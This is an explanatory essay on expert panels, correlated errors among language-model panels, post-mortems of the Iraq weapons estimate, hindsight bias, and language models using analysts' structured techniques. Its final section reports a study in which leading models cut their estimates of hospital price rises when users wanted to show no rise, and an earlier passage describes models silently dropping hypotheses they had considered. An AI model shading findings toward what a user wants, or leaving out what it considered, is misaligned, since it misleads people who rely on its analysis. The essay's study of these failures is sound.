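Those percentages overstate how well the panels agreed. If two panels each picked 5% of cases at random and called them inappropriate, they would still agree about 90% of the time, because both would usually answer "not inappropriate". After correcting for chance, agreement was about 0.5 for both treatments, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. When the researchers applied the panels' criteria to real patients, the share of treatments judged inappropriate could double depending on which panel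 had written the criteria. The heart panels agreed much better, at 0.83, on when treatment was necessary.

Later trials can check the factual part of such ratings. Trials of surgery to clear a narrowed artery in the neck generally supported the ratings a panel had given years earlier, for the types of patient that both covered. But panels rate far more types of patient than anyone will ever study in a trial, which is why doctors use panels.

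### What agreement about values means

Dalkey did not think value judgments had to be arbitrary. If a board's ranking of its company's goals is an attempt to get something right, people's answers should cluster, move closer together after feedback, and be similar across two similar groups. These are sensible tests, and a panel that failed them would deserve little attention.

However, a shared prejudice would pass all of them. Two panels of surgeons may agree because operating is usually the right choice or because they all trained to operate. Agreement between panels with different backgrounds is better evidence, although it can still reflect a belief that all doctors hold and patients don't. Dalkey also noted some evidence that people asked how they personally feel about a question hardly change their answers after seeing other people's. When a panel on values does converge, its members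 may have learned from one another, or they may have started answering a different question, such as what the group could accept.

An average can also describe a view that nobody holds. Suppose ten officials each divide 100 points between deterring an attack by the neighbour and avoiding provocation. Five give 90 points to deterrence, and five give it 10. The average is 50, which might lead a minister to call up half the reserves. Both camps could think this is the worst option, because it would alarm the neighbour without stopping an attack. A policy Delphi would give the minister the two positions and the best case for each.

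Consensus on a question of value is still useful. It shows that the panel's members could accept the decision, and it may show that discussion resolved objections that had sounded serious. It does not show that people outside the panel would agree, and the people who will bear the risk are often outside it. A medical panel could make this limit clearer by reporting its factual estimates separately from its value judgments. If nine doctors agree that an operation has a 2% risk of death and a 70% chance of relieving pain, patients can decide for themselves whether the relief is worth the risk.

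### Language models on the panel

Delphi panels take a lot of work. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) mentions studies with more than 100 participants and the burden of summarising every round. It proposes a small group of senior experts working with a language model and a human facilitator. In the method's first test, the model reproduced 95% of the conclusions that earlier expert panels had published. This is evidence that a model can save experts time on uncontroversial points, but its training data may have included those conclusions or similar ones. Reproducing the conclusions also doesn't show that the experts were right.

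Other researchers have replaced all the experts with language models. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) assembled a panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave them 40 roles, such as economist and futurist. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) used one program as the organiser and chose the characteristics of its simulated experts at random. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), language models act as both the experts and the mediator, and exchange written reasons between rounds.

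Telling a model to answer as an economist may bring up points it would otherwise have left out, but it gives the model no new information. Comparing a panel of copies with assigned roles to the same number of copies without roles would test whether the roles make the answers more accurate.

*Scalable Delphi* points out that an organiser can repeat the whole exercise with a simulated panel and change only one thing. Human experts can't do this, because they can't forget the reasons and evidence they saw in the first round. Dalkey's experiments on reasons and feedback would take an afternoon with models, but the results wouldn't necessarily apply to people.

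*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) compared groups of three models in which each model forecast real events, first alone and then after reading all three forecasts and the reasons for them. Some groups contained GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were leading models at the time, and others contained three copies of one model. When all the members had the same information, the mixed groups became about 4% more accurate by a standard score after the exchange, while the groups of copies did not improve.

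A model can also take over the organiser's job of combining human answers. *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination* (2025) tested this on the European Central Bank's quarterly survey of professional forecasters, comparing the model's combined forecasts with the simple average. The model's forecasts were significantly more accurate one year ahead. Two years ahead, the advantage was about half as large and could have been due to chance. Tests on old forecasts have to rule out the possibility that the model's training data included the actual economic outcomes.

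### What fifty copies are worth

As with the raters who graded intelligence reports, averaging removes only the errors that the members of a panel don't share. The gain is easy to calculate when all the estimates are equally accurate and free of any constant bias. Let r be the correlation between any two members' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. An average of n estimates is then as good as an average of this many independent ones:

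n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the correlation for GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and got an average of 0.77. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters.

| Number of estimates averaged | Independent estimates they are worth if r = 0.2 | If r = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| No limit | 5.0 | 1.3 |

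If the correlation between members' errors is 0.2, a panel of 50 has a typical error 54% smaller than one member's. If the correlation is 0.77, the reduction is only 12%, and most of it comes from the first three members. Copies of one model probably make even more similar errors than models from three companies do. Asking 50 copies is still worthwhile because it removes the random variation between answers, but it doesn't correct anything the model has misunderstood.

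The figure of 0.77 probably overstates how alike the models think. Two forecasters who independently give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads will be wrong by the same amount, however it lands. Some of the correlation on real events may come from this kind of chance. The human range also comes from earlier research, not from people answering the same 568 questions.

Tests with fixed answers avoid that problem, and they also show a lot of overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. For one model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, this happened 99.9% of the time. More accurate models also tended to make more similar mistakes, so better models may not make better panels. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites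 a paper on panels of AI judges whose title, *Nine judges, two effective votes*, summarizes it.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Shared mistakes are one reason the vote did worse, but a vote can also lose to the best member because the other fourteen are weaker. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The paper takes this as a sign that the group "knows" the answers, but if each question had four options, 15 people guessing at random would include a correct answer nearly 99% of the time.

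Shared errors are most dangerous on questions of value, because no outcome will expose them. Two panels, each made of 50 copies of the same model, would easily pass Dalkey's tests, because the answers within each panel would cluster and the two panels would agree. To judge whether an AI panel's view on such a question deserves any weight, a developer should compare it with the views of people who disagree with one another and check which of their arguments the panel never mentioned.

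## Post-mortems of strategic surprise and the Iraq weapons estimate

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies jointly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most of them thought it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded the following March and found almost none of this. Several official inquiries then tried to explain how so many analysts had been wrong. Many of the procedures analysts now follow began as responses to such inquiries, so it matters whether the inquiries draw the right lessons.

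### What the agencies judged, and what was there

*Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) was a National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative kind of paper the intelligence agencies write together. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched for the weapons. The WMD Commission, led by Judge Laurence Silberman and former senator Charles Robb, reported to the president in 2005. Its *Case Study* compares the estimate with what the Survey Group found.

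| Subject | Judgment in October 2002 | Main evidence | What the Iraq Survey Group found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq was rebuilding its programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade (moderate confidence) | Attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes | Iraq had not tried to rebuild after 1991 |
| Biological | Iraq had weapons, and mobile facilities for making more (high confidence) | Mostly one source, Curveball | No evidence of stockpiles or mobile facilities |
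| Chemical | Iraq had weapons (high confidence), probably 100 to 500 tonnes | Gaps in Iraq's accounts, activity at ammunition depots | No substantial stockpiles |
| Missiles | Iraq had missiles that exceeded the UN's range limit (high confidence) | Flight tests | The judgment was correct |

Some agencies dissented from parts of the estimate. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought the evidence was too weak to show that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and that the tubes were probably for artillery rockets. The Energy Department, which had expertise in centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium), agreed about the tubes but still thought the programme was under way. Air force intelligence, which had expertise in drones, doubted that Iraq was developing small ones mainly to spread chemical or biological agents. But none of these agencies disputed that Iraq had chemical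 and biological weapons.

### How a suspicion hardened

Analysts had good reasons to suspect Iraq. It had used chemical weapons, had hidden programmes from inspectors and had never accounted for all its old stocks. In November 1990 the agencies had judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon before the late 1990s, and after the 1991 war they discovered that it had been much closer to having one. The WMD Commission accepts that the suspicion was "not unreasonable", but says it gradually "hardened into a presumption". Analysts began to require proof that Iraq did not have weapons.

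This affected how analysts read the evidence about the tubes. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Analysts at the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency focused instead on the fact that the tubes could work in a centrifuge, and dismissed Iraq's talk of rockets as a cover story. Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) might have helped here, because a matrix would have shown that "could work in a centrifuge" was no evidence against rockets. But a matrix can't correct a false claim that everyone accepts, so another row would have been wrong. The US Army's rocket specialists said the tubes were too precisely made for rockets, without knowing how precisely the United States made its own comparable rockets.

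Analysts also knew that Iraq was good at hiding things, so they took a lack of evidence as a sign of successful concealment. Finding nothing should have lowered their confidence, as it should have lowered Team B's confidence about Soviet submarine detectors. But an analyst who is 90% sure that Iraq has active programmes, and assumes it can hide everything, will expect inspectors to find nothing whether or not the programmes exist. That analyst will still be 90% sure however many sites the inspectors visit.

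Jervis (2010), in *Why Intelligence Fails*, complains that the agencies assumed Iraq was deceiving them instead of testing whether it was. In one memo, the CIA treated years of fruitless searches for biological production units as a sign that Iraq had hidden them well. The agencies also paid surprisingly little attention to Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, who defected in 1995 and gave them a lot of valuable information. He told interviewers that Iraq had destroyed its old chemical and biological material.

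Another problem was what the commission calls "layering", building one judgment on another without passing on the uncertainty. The estimate said that Iraq had added much of its chemical stockpile in the past year. This rested largely on satellite pictures of activity at ammunition depots, which analysts took for movements of chemical weapons. If there was a 70% chance that they were right about the activity, and an 80% chance that such movements meant a growing stockpile, the pictures gave the conclusion only a 56% chance of being right. A reader who saw only the second step would think it was 80%.

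Layering also linked subjects that looked separate. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. Curveball's reports on biological weapons then pushed them back towards believing it did. Jervis thinks this inference could be reasonable, because a leader who makes one kind of banned weapon is more likely to make another. But one man's inventions had then raised the estimates for both chemical and biological weapons, and readers could easily have taken each estimate as support for the other. Analysts often couldn't tell whether several CIA reports came from one source or several.

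The estimate did include some warnings. On page 13, it stated that the agencies knew even less about Iraq's nuclear programme than they had before the 1991 war, but it had already stated twice that Iraq was rebuilding the programme.

### Would better analysis have reached the right answer?

In its letter to the president, the WMD Commission called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments about Iraq's weapons. It said they had collected poor intelligence, made serious errors in analyzing it, and failed to make clear how much of their analysis rested on assumptions. It wanted formal groups of contrarians who would do more than take a harder line the way Team B did in the 1970s. But it thought such groups would not be enough, because analysts need to consider other explanations for each piece of evidence from the start, not only when a critic attacks the finished judgment.

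Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, led a similar British review in 2004. The UK Government's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005) quotes and responds to its conclusions. Butler found that checks on human sources were weak and that excessive secrecy had kept an important report from the experts best able to judge it. He also found that assessments tended to be "coloured by over-reaction to previous errors". The government created a team to challenge draft assessments and told their authors to always review past judgments.

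Robert Jervis, a political scientist who had also investigated the CIA's failure to foresee the Iranian revolution, agreed that the analysts made serious errors. But he thought that correcting them would have made the analysts less certain of their conclusion without changing it. He thought the evidence was strong enough to find against Saddam in a civil suit but not to convict him in a criminal trial.

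The truth was also odd. According to the Iraq Survey Group, Saddam had destroyed his stockpiles to get relief from sanctions but kept obstructing inspectors to look strong. Jervis points out that before the war nobody, including its opponents and analysts in the Arab world, described Saddam's behaviour in anything like these terms. The commission criticised analysts for never considering that Saddam might have given up his weapons, but thought that studying Iraqi politics would probably not have changed their conclusion.

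This argument is convincing, but lower confidence would have been a bigger improvement than it sounds. An analyst who said 98% would have had a Brier score of 0.96 on whether Iraq had the weapons, while one who said 75% would have scored 0.56. Both would have been wrong, but a president who heard 75% would have had much more to learn from further inspections, which the UN resumed in Iraq in November 2002. Jervis doubts that a less confident estimate would have stopped George W. Bush, but he thinks it would have made the war harder to launch, since many Democrats, many Labour politicians in Britain and the secretary of state, Colin Powell, supported it only because they believed Iraq had the weapons.

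Politics may explain some of the certainty. The commission found no evidence of political pressure on the agencies' assessments. The Carnegie Endowment (2005), a think tank, found this hard to believe, because the commission had itself described an analyst whose director accused him of "making waves". That analyst had to leave the CIA's weapons centre, as did another who pressed for a reassessment of Iraq's chemical weapons. The commission called their treatment bad management.

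Jervis tested the claim about pressure with comparisons. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also believed that Iraq had active programmes, and American agencies resisted strong pressure to say that Saddam was working with al-Qaeda. Pressure therefore can't be the main reason for the original belief. It better explains why the agencies did not reassess in the last months before the invasion, when inspectors found nothing. Jervis suspects that analysts stopped examining the evidence carefully once they thought war was certain, though he still treats this as a conjecture in *The mother of all post-mortems* (Jervis, 2017). If he is right, a better technique for weighing evidence would not have helped, because analysts saw no point in weighing it.

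### Signals, noise and the price of each cure

Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor is the classic account of a surprise attack. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages in 1941, and ten days before the attack, commanders in Hawaii received a "war warning" that listed the Philippines, Thailand and Borneo as possible targets, but not Hawaii. Wohlstetter argued that the Americans had plenty of signals that Japan would attack Pearl Harbor, but also a mass of noise, meaning information that was irrelevant or pointed somewhere else. It was easy to tell the signals from the noise only after the attack.

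The same is true of the attacks of September 11, 2001. In retrospect, reports of Arab men at American flying schools look like an obvious clue. Jervis is sure that if the terrorists had used trucks full of chemicals, investigators would have found overlooked reports of Arab men at truck-driving schools. Iraq was a different kind of failure, because the agencies had few good signals to miss and saw a pattern in the noise.

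In a 1978 article, the political scientist Richard Betts argued that intelligence failures are inevitable and that every remedy has drawbacks. If analysts warn more readily, they raise more false alarms, and leaders stop listening. If analysts always assume the worst, governments waste money and may provoke the enemy they fear. If an agency makes devil's advocacy routine, people learn to ignore the advocate. Betts concluded that governments need some tolerance for disaster.

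The Iraq estimate supports Betts in two ways. First, the agencies had underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes before 1991, tried to correct for this, and then overestimated them. Second, the remedies for September 11 and for Iraq conflict, because bringing analysts together to share information can easily lead them to share assumptions too. After September 11, critics blamed agencies for not sharing what they knew, and reformers wanted to combine their information in new centres. In the Iraq case, the commission found that most analysts already "were thinking the same thing", and it wanted more competition between agencies.

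But the trade-off Betts describes is strict only if the quality of the evidence stays the same. The National Research Council recommends signal detection theory, which measures separately how well people distinguish real threats from false ones and how willing they are to warn. For example, critics who object to 60% of bad estimates and 10% of good ones might catch 80% of the bad ones by objecting more often, but they might then also object to 30% of the good ones. With better evidence, they might catch 80% of the bad ones while still objecting to only 10% of the good ones.

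Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, made a similar case in a 2013 book that compared surprise attacks with attacks that intelligence helped stop. He found that general warnings rarely lead to action, and that stopping an attack requires precise information about it and leaders willing to listen. Six months after Pearl Harbor, for example, codebreakers worked out that Japan would attack Midway and roughly when, and the American commander believed them. In an earlier study of 176 failed terrorist plots against American targets, Dahl found that police work and informants usually mattered more than imaginative analysis.

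This is good evidence that warning can improve, but mainly for attacks that someone has already started to plan. It is less encouraging for estimates like the one on Iraq. Only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew about some of his decisions to give up weapons, and the commission thought doubts would have remained even if a spy had reached one of them.

### Knowing how it ended

Investigators have an advantage over the analysts they judge, because they know what happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested how this knowledge affects judgment in his 1975 paper *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Israeli students read about little-known events, such as an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, each with four possible outcomes. One group did not learn how the event ended. Four other groups each read that a different outcome was the true one, so three of the four received false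 information. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the passage.

Students who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. The estimated chance of a Gurka victory rose from 21.3% to 38.4% among students who thought it had happened. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across all the events, and the estimate rose in every one, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

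Learning the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. In one group of students, those who thought the British had won rated the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" 5.8 out of 7 for relevance, while those who thought the Gurkas had won rated it 4.1. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they still overestimated how much they would have foreseen.

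FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the work and two failures. The successful attempt repeated the second experiment with 890 people. One of the failures, from 2025, concluded that the original finding was hard to replicate. But a 2004 meta-analysis of 95 studies of hindsight bias found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. The bias is probably real but moderate, and the exact figures from 1975 deserve less confidence than the general result.

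Raising a probability after learning the outcome is sometimes reasonable. Someone who finds out that Iraq had no weapons also learns that the sources were worse than they seemed, and should trust similar sources less in future. But it is a mistake to assume that the analysts could have known this in 2002.

Jervis suggests asking whether an inquiry would have written the same report if the weapons had turned up. He thinks this is implausible, even though the analysts' reasoning would have been the same. An inquiry could reduce the effect of hindsight by giving the evidence to outside analysts who don't know the outcome. This is possible even for a famous case, since Martha Whitesmith disguised the Iraq intelligence for her experiment on analysis of competing hypotheses. If most of the outsiders made the same mistake, the inquiry would have less reason to blame the original analysts.

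### Studying only the failures

Suppose analysts write 100 estimates and never question their main assumption in 75 of them. Of those 75, 15 turn out to be badly wrong, as do 5 of the other 25. The failure rate is 20% in both groups, so questioning the assumption made no difference. Now suppose an inquiry studies only the 20 failures. It finds that analysts left the main assumption unquestioned in 15 of them and concludes that this caused the failures, because it hasn't looked at the 60 good estimates in which analysts did the same.

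Inquiries rarely compare failures with successes, because nobody demands an investigation when things go well. Jervis suspects that analysts agree with each other as much in successful estimates as in failed ones. Butler was a partial exception, since he also looked at intelligence on Libya, Iran, North Korea and the nuclear smuggler A.Q. Khan, and called all four cases successes "to a greater or lesser extent". He credited close collaboration between the collectors, analysts and users of intelligence. But to show that collaboration made the difference, he would also have had to find less of it in the Iraq case.

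The war in Ukraine is a better comparison, because the same agencies were right about one part of it and wrong about another. From late 2021, American officials warned that Russia was preparing a full-scale invasion, and they released intelligence to convince sceptical allies. Russia invaded on February 24, 2022. American officials also feared that Kyiv might fall within days, but it held. Scott Berrier, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, later told senators that he had doubted the Ukrainians' will to fight, which he called a bad assessment.

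French intelligence made nearly the opposite mistake. France's most senior general, Thierry Burkhard, said after the invasion that his services had expected the conquest of Ukraine to be monstrously costly, and so thought Russia would choose another option. They were right about the cost, but Russia invaded anyway. Sherman Kent had described the same error after American analysts failed to foresee that the Soviet Union would put missiles in Cuba in 1962: "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make such a mistake." To predict what leaders will do, analysts need to know what those leaders believe the costs are, rather than the actual costs.

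Comparing the forecast about Kyiv with the judgment about whether there would be an invasion suggests that evidence about a country's forces can show that it is ready to attack, but is a poor guide to how hard the other side will resist. An inquiry that studied only the forecast about Kyiv might have concluded that American analysts relied too much on counting troops and tanks. Analysts who followed that advice might have missed the invasion, because the troops and tanks were also an important reason to expect it.

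### Does looking back improve later performance?

The best evidence that people can learn from looking back comes from after-action reviews, which armies developed and hospitals and airlines also use. Soon after an exercise or a real task, the people who took part discuss what they meant to do, what happened and what they should do differently. In 2013, Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli combined 46 samples with a total of 2,136 participants and found that the reviews improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations. In 2021, Nathanael Keiser and Winfred Arthur combined 61 studies and found an improvement of 0.79. If performance follows a bell curve, the average person or team that held a review did better than roughly 75% to 79% of those that did not.

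These effects are large, but the studies' conditions were very different from those of the Iraq inquiries. People in the studies typically reviewed their own work within hours and then did a similar task again. Outsiders wrote the Iraq reports years after analysts had made their main mistakes, and the analysts would never face the same question again. The meta-analyses therefore support regular reviews of short-term forecasts more than commissions of inquiry.

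Reviews should probably include successes. In 2005, Shmuel Ellis and Inbar Davidi compared two companies of Israeli soldiers practising navigation. Soldiers who reviewed both their successes and their failures improved more than those who reviewed only their failures. With only two companies, some other difference between them might explain the result, but the result fits the argument that reviewing failures alone is misleading.

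A premortem is meant to give people the benefit of hindsight in advance. Gary Klein, the psychologist who developed it, wrote in 2007 that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. He was citing a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, which doesn't quite support the claim. They found that people gave more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain, but they did not check whether the reasons were correct. Placing the event in the past rather than the future made little difference. Fischhoff likewise reported that it did not change how likely people thought events were.

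In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 people to evaluate a university's plan for a flu epidemic. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who listed its pros and cons or only criticised it. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident at the start, and the study could not show whether they were.

Even so, a premortem seems well suited to the Iraq estimate. The analysts could have imagined that it was 2004, that inspectors had searched the whole country and that there were no weapons. They would then have had to explain the absence of weapons, a possibility that nobody had raised. They might have suggested that Saddam was bluffing, that the main source on biological weapons was lying, or that the tubes really were for rockets. These explanations are easy to think of now that we know there were no weapons, so only an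 experiment could show whether analysts in 2002 would have thought of them.

Every post-mortem also depends on a claim about what would have happened otherwise, such as that the estimate would have been more accurate if the agencies had used red teams. Nobody can rerun 2002 to check this. IARPA's FOCUS programme (Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings) avoided the problem by using simulated worlds. Participants study what happened in a simulation and estimate what would have happened if one thing had been different. The researchers can then change that one thing and rerun the simulation to get the answer.

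For example, a simulated country attacks its neighbour, and the question is whether it would have attacked if the neighbour had called up its reserves. The researchers add the call-up and run the simulation 1,000 times, and the country attacks in 300 of them. Someone who had put the chance of an attack at 20% was off by 10 percentage points, while someone who had said that a call-up would certainly have prevented it was off by 30. Researchers can use such scores to compare different ways of answering "what if" questions.

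Participants may do well in a simulation because they have worked out its rules rather than because they reason well about history, and real leaders are less predictable than simulated ones. But the members of an official inquiry could take a test like this before they start work. If they were very confident and often wrong about what would have happened in a simulated world, the government would have a good reason to be cautious about their recommendations for the real one.

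## Language models told to use analysts' techniques

Analysts complain that structured techniques are slow, and most analysts in the British trial of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) departed from the scoring rule they had just learned. A language model can fill in a matrix in seconds and repeat a procedure as often as asked. If the techniques disappoint mainly because people are too busy or unwilling to follow them, models should benefit from them more than people do.

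### Rebuilding a case from its report

*Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with HypoArena, a benchmark of 988 cases. In each case, a model reads a set of unexplained facts and suggests hypotheses worth investigating. Of these cases, 625 come from papers in biomedicine, machine learning and social science. The other 363 are investigations drawn from company accounts paired with professional commentary, reports on computer failures, and American government reports on accidents.

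Such documents contain the answer, so the researchers had GPT-5.4 write up the facts of each case without the conclusions. For an industrial accident, it kept the timeline, instrument readings, maintenance history and alarms, and left out the agency's verdict, its recommendations and words such as "caused". For the scientific papers, it also drew on literature available before each paper was published. A second AI program checked whether the write-up gave the answer away and sent it back for revision if it did. Human experts then reviewed 60 of the cases and approved 92% of them, but none of the 60 were accidents or computer failures.

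Cases rebuilt like this are probably easier than real ones. The people who wrote the accident report had already left out most of the irrelevant facts, and GPT-5.4 had the verdict when it selected from the rest. Fischhoff's students thought different facts were relevant once they knew how a war had ended, and a model that writes up a case may make the same mistake. HypoArena also contains much less noise than an analyst had to search for signals in 1941.

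### Comparing rival hypotheses

A case can have several reasonable hypotheses, so Zhong and colleagues used another language model, seed-2.0-pro, to judge answers rather than marking them against a key. It compares two models' answers to the same case and decides which is better, and by how much. The criteria are whether the hypotheses fit the facts, go beyond the obvious and come with good supporting evidence. Where a model may submit several hypotheses, the criteria also include whether they cover a wide range, differ from one another and would help an investigator. The judge compares every pair twice, in both orders, to offset any bias towards the answer that comes first.

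As a result, the benchmark doesn't measure whether a model's list includes the right explanation, even for accidents whose cause investigators established. A model can win with a well-argued list that omits the true cause. Counting how often models list the true cause would have been useful. For the Iraq estimate, a longer or better-argued list would have helped only if it included the possibility that Saddam Hussein had given up his weapons.

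### What twelve techniques did to fifteen models

Each of the 15 models answered every case in two ways. In one, it simply gave its hypotheses. In the other, it could choose from 12 techniques adapted from a handbook by Heuer and Pherson, and could apply several in turn, using its notes from one in the next. The techniques included ACH with Heuer's original rule, brainstorming, an assumptions check, devil's advocacy, a premortem, and "red hat" analysis, in which the model reasons from the point of view of the people involved.

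The judge's verdicts go into a rating system like the one for chess players. A model's original rating had almost no correlation (−0.10) with how its rating changed when it used the techniques, although the weakest model, Kimi K2.5, gained 88 points and one of the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, lost 58.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the model. But averaging their published ratings by field shows that it also depends on the kind of case:

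| Change in rating with the techniques | Scientific cases | Investigations | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | +33 | +144 | +88 |
| GLM-5.1 | −34 | +72 | +19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +4 | +11 | +7 |
| GPT-5.4 | −11 | +24 | +6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −54 | −34 | −44 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −101 | −15 | −58 |
| Average of all 15 models | −25 | +25 | 0 |

All 15 models benefited more from the techniques on investigations than on scientific cases. The results are not independent, because every model faced the same cases and the same judge, but the pattern is too regular to dismiss. It is also encouraging for the techniques' defenders, because Heuer and Pherson wrote for investigators rather than experimenters.

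Another possible explanation is that models had to submit exactly one hypothesis for a scientific case but could submit several for an investigation. Techniques that generate many ideas may be of little use to a model that then has to pick one. Asking for several hypotheses in the scientific cases would show which explanation is right.

Zhong and colleagues suggest another reason for the losses, which they call candidate compression. In some of the working notes they read, a model developed several good lines of thought and then dropped most of them from its final answer. This would be a serious fault in an AI judgment aid, because the user wouldn't learn what else the model had considered. But candidate compression doesn't explain much of Claude Opus 4.6's loss. About 87% of that loss came from scientific cases, where the model's answer contained one hypothesis with or without the techniques.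 The techniques may have led it to keep the wrong one. In finance, where it could submit several, the judge rated the breadth of its answers almost the same with the techniques (4.24 out of 5) as without them (4.23).

The results are for the whole set of techniques, so they don't show whether ACH's scoring rule did any harm or whether the assumptions check accounted for all the benefit.

### What 88 points are worth

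Rating systems of this kind give each competitor a strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of both. The ratings are the strengths on a logarithmic scale. Zhong and colleagues do not print their scale, but they start every model at 1500, as chess ratings often do. If they also use the usual chess scale, a lead of d points means a winning chance, leaving ties aside, of

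1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

An 88-point gain means the judge would prefer Kimi K2.5's answers with the techniques about 62% of the time. A 58-point loss means it would prefer Claude Opus 4.6's answers without them about 58% of the time. Both differences are noticeable but not dramatic.

Against all opponents, Kimi K2.5's share of wins rose from 11.9% to 21.1%, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 71.8% to 57.1%. Claude Opus 4.6's rating changed less, but its share of wins changed more, because Kimi K2.5 was so far behind most of its opponents that it lost to them even with its higher rating. Kimi K2.5's successor, Kimi K2.6, scored 270 points higher without using any techniques, so a developer with a weak model would have gained three times as much from switching to a better one as from using the whole handbook.

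### Can the judge be trusted?

Experts in finance, social science and biomedicine made 1,500 comparisons of their own. Their overall ranking put about 95% of pairs of models in the same order as the AI judge's. The two rankings agreed nearly perfectly in finance, but on only about three pairs in four in biomedicine. A second AI judge produced a similar ranking, although the two AI judges agreed on only 66% of individual comparisons. As with the human raters who graded intelligence reports, the benchmark is therefore much better at ranking models over hundreds of cases than at picking the better of two answers to one case.

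The experts checked the ranking of models. Their check doesn't show whether experts would agree that a given model improved or got worse with the techniques, which is the more interesting question here.

The researchers also had the judge score each answer separately from 1 to 5. The average scores for all the models, with and without techniques, were between 4.00 and 4.73. A judge gives a 4 or a 5 to an answer with no obvious faults, and has to look more closely only when comparing it with another answer. Zhong and colleagues therefore rely on the head-to-head comparisons, which is reasonable.

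But the two methods sometimes give opposite results. The techniques slightly lowered Kimi K2.5's average on the separate scores, from 4.08 to 4.02. In finance, its score for insight rose from 3.09 to 3.40, but its score for fitting the facts fell from 4.52 to 3.66 and its score for supporting evidence fell from 4.37 to 3.51. Yet in head-to-head comparisons on the same finance cases, its rating rose by 207 points. Perhaps a judge comparing two answers gives more weight to an interesting idea than to careful support, even when instructed to penalise speculation. Or perhaps the separate scores are too crude to mean much. The experts agreed closely with the judge in finance, which supports the second explanation, unless they also gave more weight to interesting ideas.

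The models in HypoArena include Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which their makers have since replaced. No results for newer models seem to be public. The changes varied so much between models of the same generation that the figures may not hold for the next one.

### When the user wants a particular answer

HypoArena's instructions were neutral, but officials often want a particular conclusion. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) tested how 14 models respond to that kind of preference. They simulated five years of prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which merged with others. At the merged hospitals, they raised prices by 7% to 10% in three departments and left the other three unchanged, so the average rise at those hospitals was about 4.2% by the end. The models could run code, but finding the right answer still took some skill because the rises were gradual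 and prices also varied a lot at random.

Some requests began "I want to determine whether hospitals raise prices post merger." Others began "I want to show that hospitals raise prices" or "I want to show that hospitals did not raise prices." The data were the same in every version, and most models answered each version 30 times.

Accuracy is how close a model's estimates came to the truth after the neutral request. For stability, Allen and Peterson calculated how much of its estimate a model gave up when the user wanted to show no rise:

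(neutral estimate − estimate under pressure) / neutral estimate

A model that estimates a 4% rise when asked neutrally and a 1% rise under pressure has cut its estimate by three quarters. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 were among the most accurate models, but all of them reduced their estimates sharply under pressure. Newer models tended to be more accurate but less stable. The pattern was similar when the researchers relabelled the hospitals as shops.

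Allen and Peterson conclude that accuracy and stability can trade off. A model that can analyse the data in many ways can also find an analysis that gives the user the desired answer, and a model that is good at working out what people mean will also detect which answer they want. This is plausible, but the evidence for a general trade-off is weaker than the evidence that leading models give users the answer they want. Fourteen models from four companies are a small sample. The measure also makes bad analysts look stable, because a model that wrongly finds no rise when asked neutrally has no correct finding to abandon. Allen and Peterson also acknowledge that the trade-off may come from how companies currently train their models.

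One could also object that the models did as they were told. Someone who asks a lawyer to show that a client is innocent doesn't expect a balanced report. Allen and Peterson reply that a helpful analyst may choose a kind way to present a result but should not change the number. That seems right if the user takes the number as a finding. Much would depend on whether the model disclosed that it had picked the most favourable method, but the researchers did not record this.

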